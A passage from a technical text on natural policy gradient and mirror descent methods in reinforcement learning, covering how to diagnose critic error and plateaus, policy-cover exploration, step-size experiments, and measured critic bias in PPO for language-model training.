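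Gradient descent on these samples returns the average of its last half of iterates. The critic repeats the whole fit a few times and keeps the result that lies closest to a majority of the others, which protects against an unlucky run. With ε_stat and ε_approx as mean squared errors, the number of steps is of order

m·t_mix³/ε_stat + (b²/σ)·t_mix·(1 + ε_approx/ε_stat).

The second term contains ε_approx because the misfit acts as extra noise in the regression. For m = 10, t_mix = 10, b²/σ = 100 and both errors equal to 0.01, the first term is 1,000,000 and the second is 2,000, so the noise from the misfit hardly matters.

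The first term can be improved by at most logarithmic factors. Arda and Eryilmaz construct problems with 2m states and one action in which the features fit exactly, yet every algorithm needs at least that order of samples, even with a simulator. This lower bound applies only to the critic. The total for the whole method has a further factor of χ(χ²C₊ + C_*), which nobody has shown to be necessary. In the tabular case, planning with an estimated model needs fewer samples than any method that requires an accurate critic for every policy.

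### Tests for the cause of a plateau

The most direct test is to return to a saved policy from the plateau and change one thing at a time.

| Change | Cause if the return rises | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| More samples per fit | statistical error | adds data on rare pairs, so it can also help with coverage |
| Richer features | approximation error | more weights to fit, and possibly a larger κ |
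| Another ν | coverage | changes the best fit, so the regression loss may go up |
| More iterations or larger steps | optimisation | larger steps average over fewer past critics |

A few measurements can narrow the search before anyone pays for such runs. The first is the critic's mean squared error. The regression loss overstates it, because the sampled returns are noisy. If G₁ and G₂ are two independent returns from the same state-action pair, then

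E[(Q̂ − G₁)(Q̂ − G₂)] = (Q̂ − Q)²,

since the noise averages out of the product. For a true value of 5, an estimate of 5.5 and returns with a standard deviation of 3, the ordinary squared residual averages 9.25 and the product averages 0.25. Averaging the product over fresh data estimates ε_stat + ε_approx. If it stops falling as the fit gets more samples, what remains is ε_approx.

The predicted gain is how much the fitted value would rise if the policy switched to the critic's highest-valued action in the states it visits. If the gain is large, the policy is not yet greedy with respect to the critic, and more or larger steps may help. If it is near zero, more or larger steps will not help, and the critic has to change.

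The error term A can also be measured. By the performance difference lemma, the true gain of an update, averaged over the new policy's visits, is (1−γ)(V_{k+1} − V_k). Subtracting this from the average predicted gain over the same visits gives the signed version of A_k. This requires only evaluating both policies and recording the critic's values along the new policy's runs.

The term B depends on the optimal policy's visits, so one cannot measure it directly. But any better policy, such as one from a demonstration or another run, can stand in for the optimal one. In the earlier problem with states x and y, suppose the current policy goes right with probability 0.01 and someone supplies the policy that always goes right. Along the supplied policy's runs, the critic predicts that switching to that policy loses an average of 0.91 per decision. The actual values from x are 9 and 4.91, so the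 true average gain is 0.1 · 4.09 = 0.41. The critic therefore predicts a loss where there is a gain, even though its mean squared error on its own data is small.

Changing one thing at a time can fail when two causes act together. The same problem shows how:

| Features | Fitting runs start | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One per action | in x, with the policy's actions | left ranks first, and the gap tends to 4 |
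| One per action | in all four pairs equally | left still ranks first, 4.87 to 4.41 |
| One per pair | in x, with the policy's actions | exact with unlimited data, but "right in y" is 1 sample in 11,000 |
| One per pair | in all four pairs equally | "right in y" is 1 sample in 39, and the policy becomes optimal |

With 10,000 samples per fit, better coverage alone does not help, and richer features alone leave a 41% chance that a fit has no data on the action that matters. A user who tried each remedy separately might wrongly rule out both.

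### Policies that stop trying other actions

Increasing step sizes make this shortage of data worse. In the earlier one-state example, 10 iterations reduced the worse action's probability to about 0.00000005. If the policy chose every action, that action would appear an average of 0.05 times in a million samples, too rarely to correct an early mistake about it. If the first action of each fitting run is instead drawn uniformly from the two actions, the worse action makes up at least 5% of the data at γ = 0.9.

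This remedy works only in states where fitting runs can start. If every run has to begin in one state, ordinary policy gradient methods may need a number of samples that is exponential in the horizon. Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues (2020), in *PC-PG*, respond with a policy cover, which is a growing collection of policies that together reach as much of the problem as possible. Each round of their algorithm has four steps:

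1. Add up the second-moment matrices of the features that each policy in the cover visits, plus the identity matrix. Call the sum Σ.
2. Treat a pair as known if φᵀΣ⁻¹φ is at most a threshold β, and give every unknown pair a bonus reward of 1/(1−γ).
3. Run NPG on the rewards with bonuses, starting the fitting runs from the states and actions that the cover visits.
4. Add the resulting policy to the cover.

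The bonus equals the largest possible value of an entire run, so the method strongly favors policies that reach unknown pairs. The definition of a known pair limits the critic's statistical error at each such pair. The search cannot go on for long, because each new policy that often reaches unknown pairs enlarges Σ in a new direction. If no feature vector is longer than 1, the probabilities of reaching unknown pairs sum to at most 2m log(N+1)/β over N rounds.

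The best policy in the cover falls short of any comparison policy in the log-linear class by at most 2√(|A|ε_bias)/(1−γ) plus a term that shrinks with more data. This error floor is the same as in the regret argument and includes neither ϑ nor a coefficient for the start distribution. The bound on the number of samples is of order 1/((1−γ)^15 ε^11), multiplied by m³ and the eighth power of a bound on the weights. At γ = 0.9, the factor 1/(1−γ)^15 alone is 10^15.

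A policy cover encourages exploration only of state-action pairs that its features can distinguish from those already tried. If the features in the two-state problem are one indicator per action, every pair counts as known once the cover has tried both actions often enough in x, so the agent gets no bonus for going to y. With one indicator per state-action pair, "right in y" is unknown at first, and the agent earns the bonus for trying it.

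### Experiments on mismatch and step size

Arda and Eryilmaz tested how long the mismatch ratio stays near its worst value. They ran PMD with exact critics and increasing steps for 60 iterations on four kinds of problem:

- 80 random problems with 20 states and 4 actions, each starting from the worst policy
- a queue with ten servers, where the agent admits or rejects customers of four priorities
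- a 5×5 grid where moves slip with probability 0.1
- Jack's car rental, a textbook problem about moving cars between two locations, with 441 states and 11 actions

The last three each had 80 random starting policies. The median peak of the ratio was between 14 and 372, depending on the problem. Within 20 to 40 iterations, the ratio typically fell by a factor of 10 to 1,000 and stayed low. It ended near 1 in three of the problems and near 7.5 in the grid. The gap shrank much faster than the worst-case rate.

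The critics here were exact, so this pattern may not hold with an inexact critic, which could keep the policy where the ratio stays large. If the pattern did hold, the long-run floor would be far below the floor for the peak ratio.

In a second experiment, Arda and Eryilmaz added noise to the critic in a three-state problem. The noise was uniform between −0.01 and 0.01 and independent at every iteration. They increased the step size by 5% per iteration, starting from 0.01, 0.1 or 1, and averaged 100 runs for each starting value. All three schedules ended with a gap of about 0.00003. The ratio χ in this problem is around 300, so the theorem's floor is about 6, even though no average reward exceeds 1. Raising the noise from 0.001 to 0.1 increased the final gap only modestly, because noise can do little harm once it only reverses choices between nearly equal actions.

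This result supports the claim that the initial step size does not affect the floor, but the test is limited. All three schedules grow at the same rate, so they give past critics the same relative weights. With 5% growth, averaging over past critics reduces the standard deviation of independent noise to 16% of a single estimate's. Faster growth would reduce it less. The experiment also has no approximation error, which would not average out because it would be similar from one iteration to the next.

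Alfano and colleagues tested AMPO with neural networks on CartPole, where the maximum score is 500, and Acrobot, where it is −80. They took an existing implementation of proximal policy optimization (PPO) and replaced its loss and its projection. They compared five mirror maps: negative entropy, hyperbolic entropy, the Euclidean norm and two versions of Tsallis entropy. The results are averages over 100 runs according to the text, but 50 according to the figure caption. Negative entropy, which corresponds to NPG, did not appear to be the best choice. The step size was always 1, so the runs do not test the linear rate. Without a measurement of the regression error, the runs also cannot show whether the mirror maps' plateaus differed because of the fit or the optimisation.

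### Measured critic error and coverage in larger systems

A few studies have measured the critic directly in deep reinforcement learning. In 2018, *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* found that the learned value function differed from the true one by about 50%. It also found that gradient estimates based on the true values had much lower variance than estimates based on the learned ones.

Such checks are easier with language models. In reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, so one can restart from any point in an answer, sample several continuations and use their success rate to estimate the state's value. *VinePPO* (2024) compared PPO's value network with such estimates for a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and found that the network's predictions were biased. Its method replaces the network with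 averages over extra continuations.

*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) describes a bias it calls value flattening, in which the critic gives similar values to different points in the same answer. The effect appeared in both language-model reasoning and a small controlled decision problem, and it grew with the number of states. Every point in an answer has the same final reward as its training target, so the loss favours similar predictions. The result resembles the critic that cannot distinguish x from y, but here the training causes it and richer features may not help.

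Flattening matters most if it changes the ranking of actions. *TPPO* (2026) compares the change in the critic's value between two points in an answer with the change in the sampled estimates. If the signs differ, the critic's advantages order the two points differently from the sampled estimates. This test is closer than mean squared error to the ordering conditions for convergence.

None of these measurements can be used directly in the floors above, because PPO uses its critic differently from Q-NPG and adds other errors. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) has separate terms for a critic that lags behind the policy, finite batches, clipped updates and a mismatch in the trajectories. Approximation error adds to these. PPO can therefore plateau for more reasons than the four in the table of tests.

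When the reward is success or failure, a simple measure of coverage is the probability that the initial model succeeds. If this probability is 0.001, only 6% of batches of 64 answers contain a success, and the rest carry no signal. *TailSFT* (2026) uses pass@K, the chance that at least one of K answers is right, because the exact coverage depends on unknown probabilities. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a model first trained on the correct derivation reached about 85% exact matches under reinforcement learning. The unmodified model stalled near 10% because it rarely sampled the full chain of reasoning.
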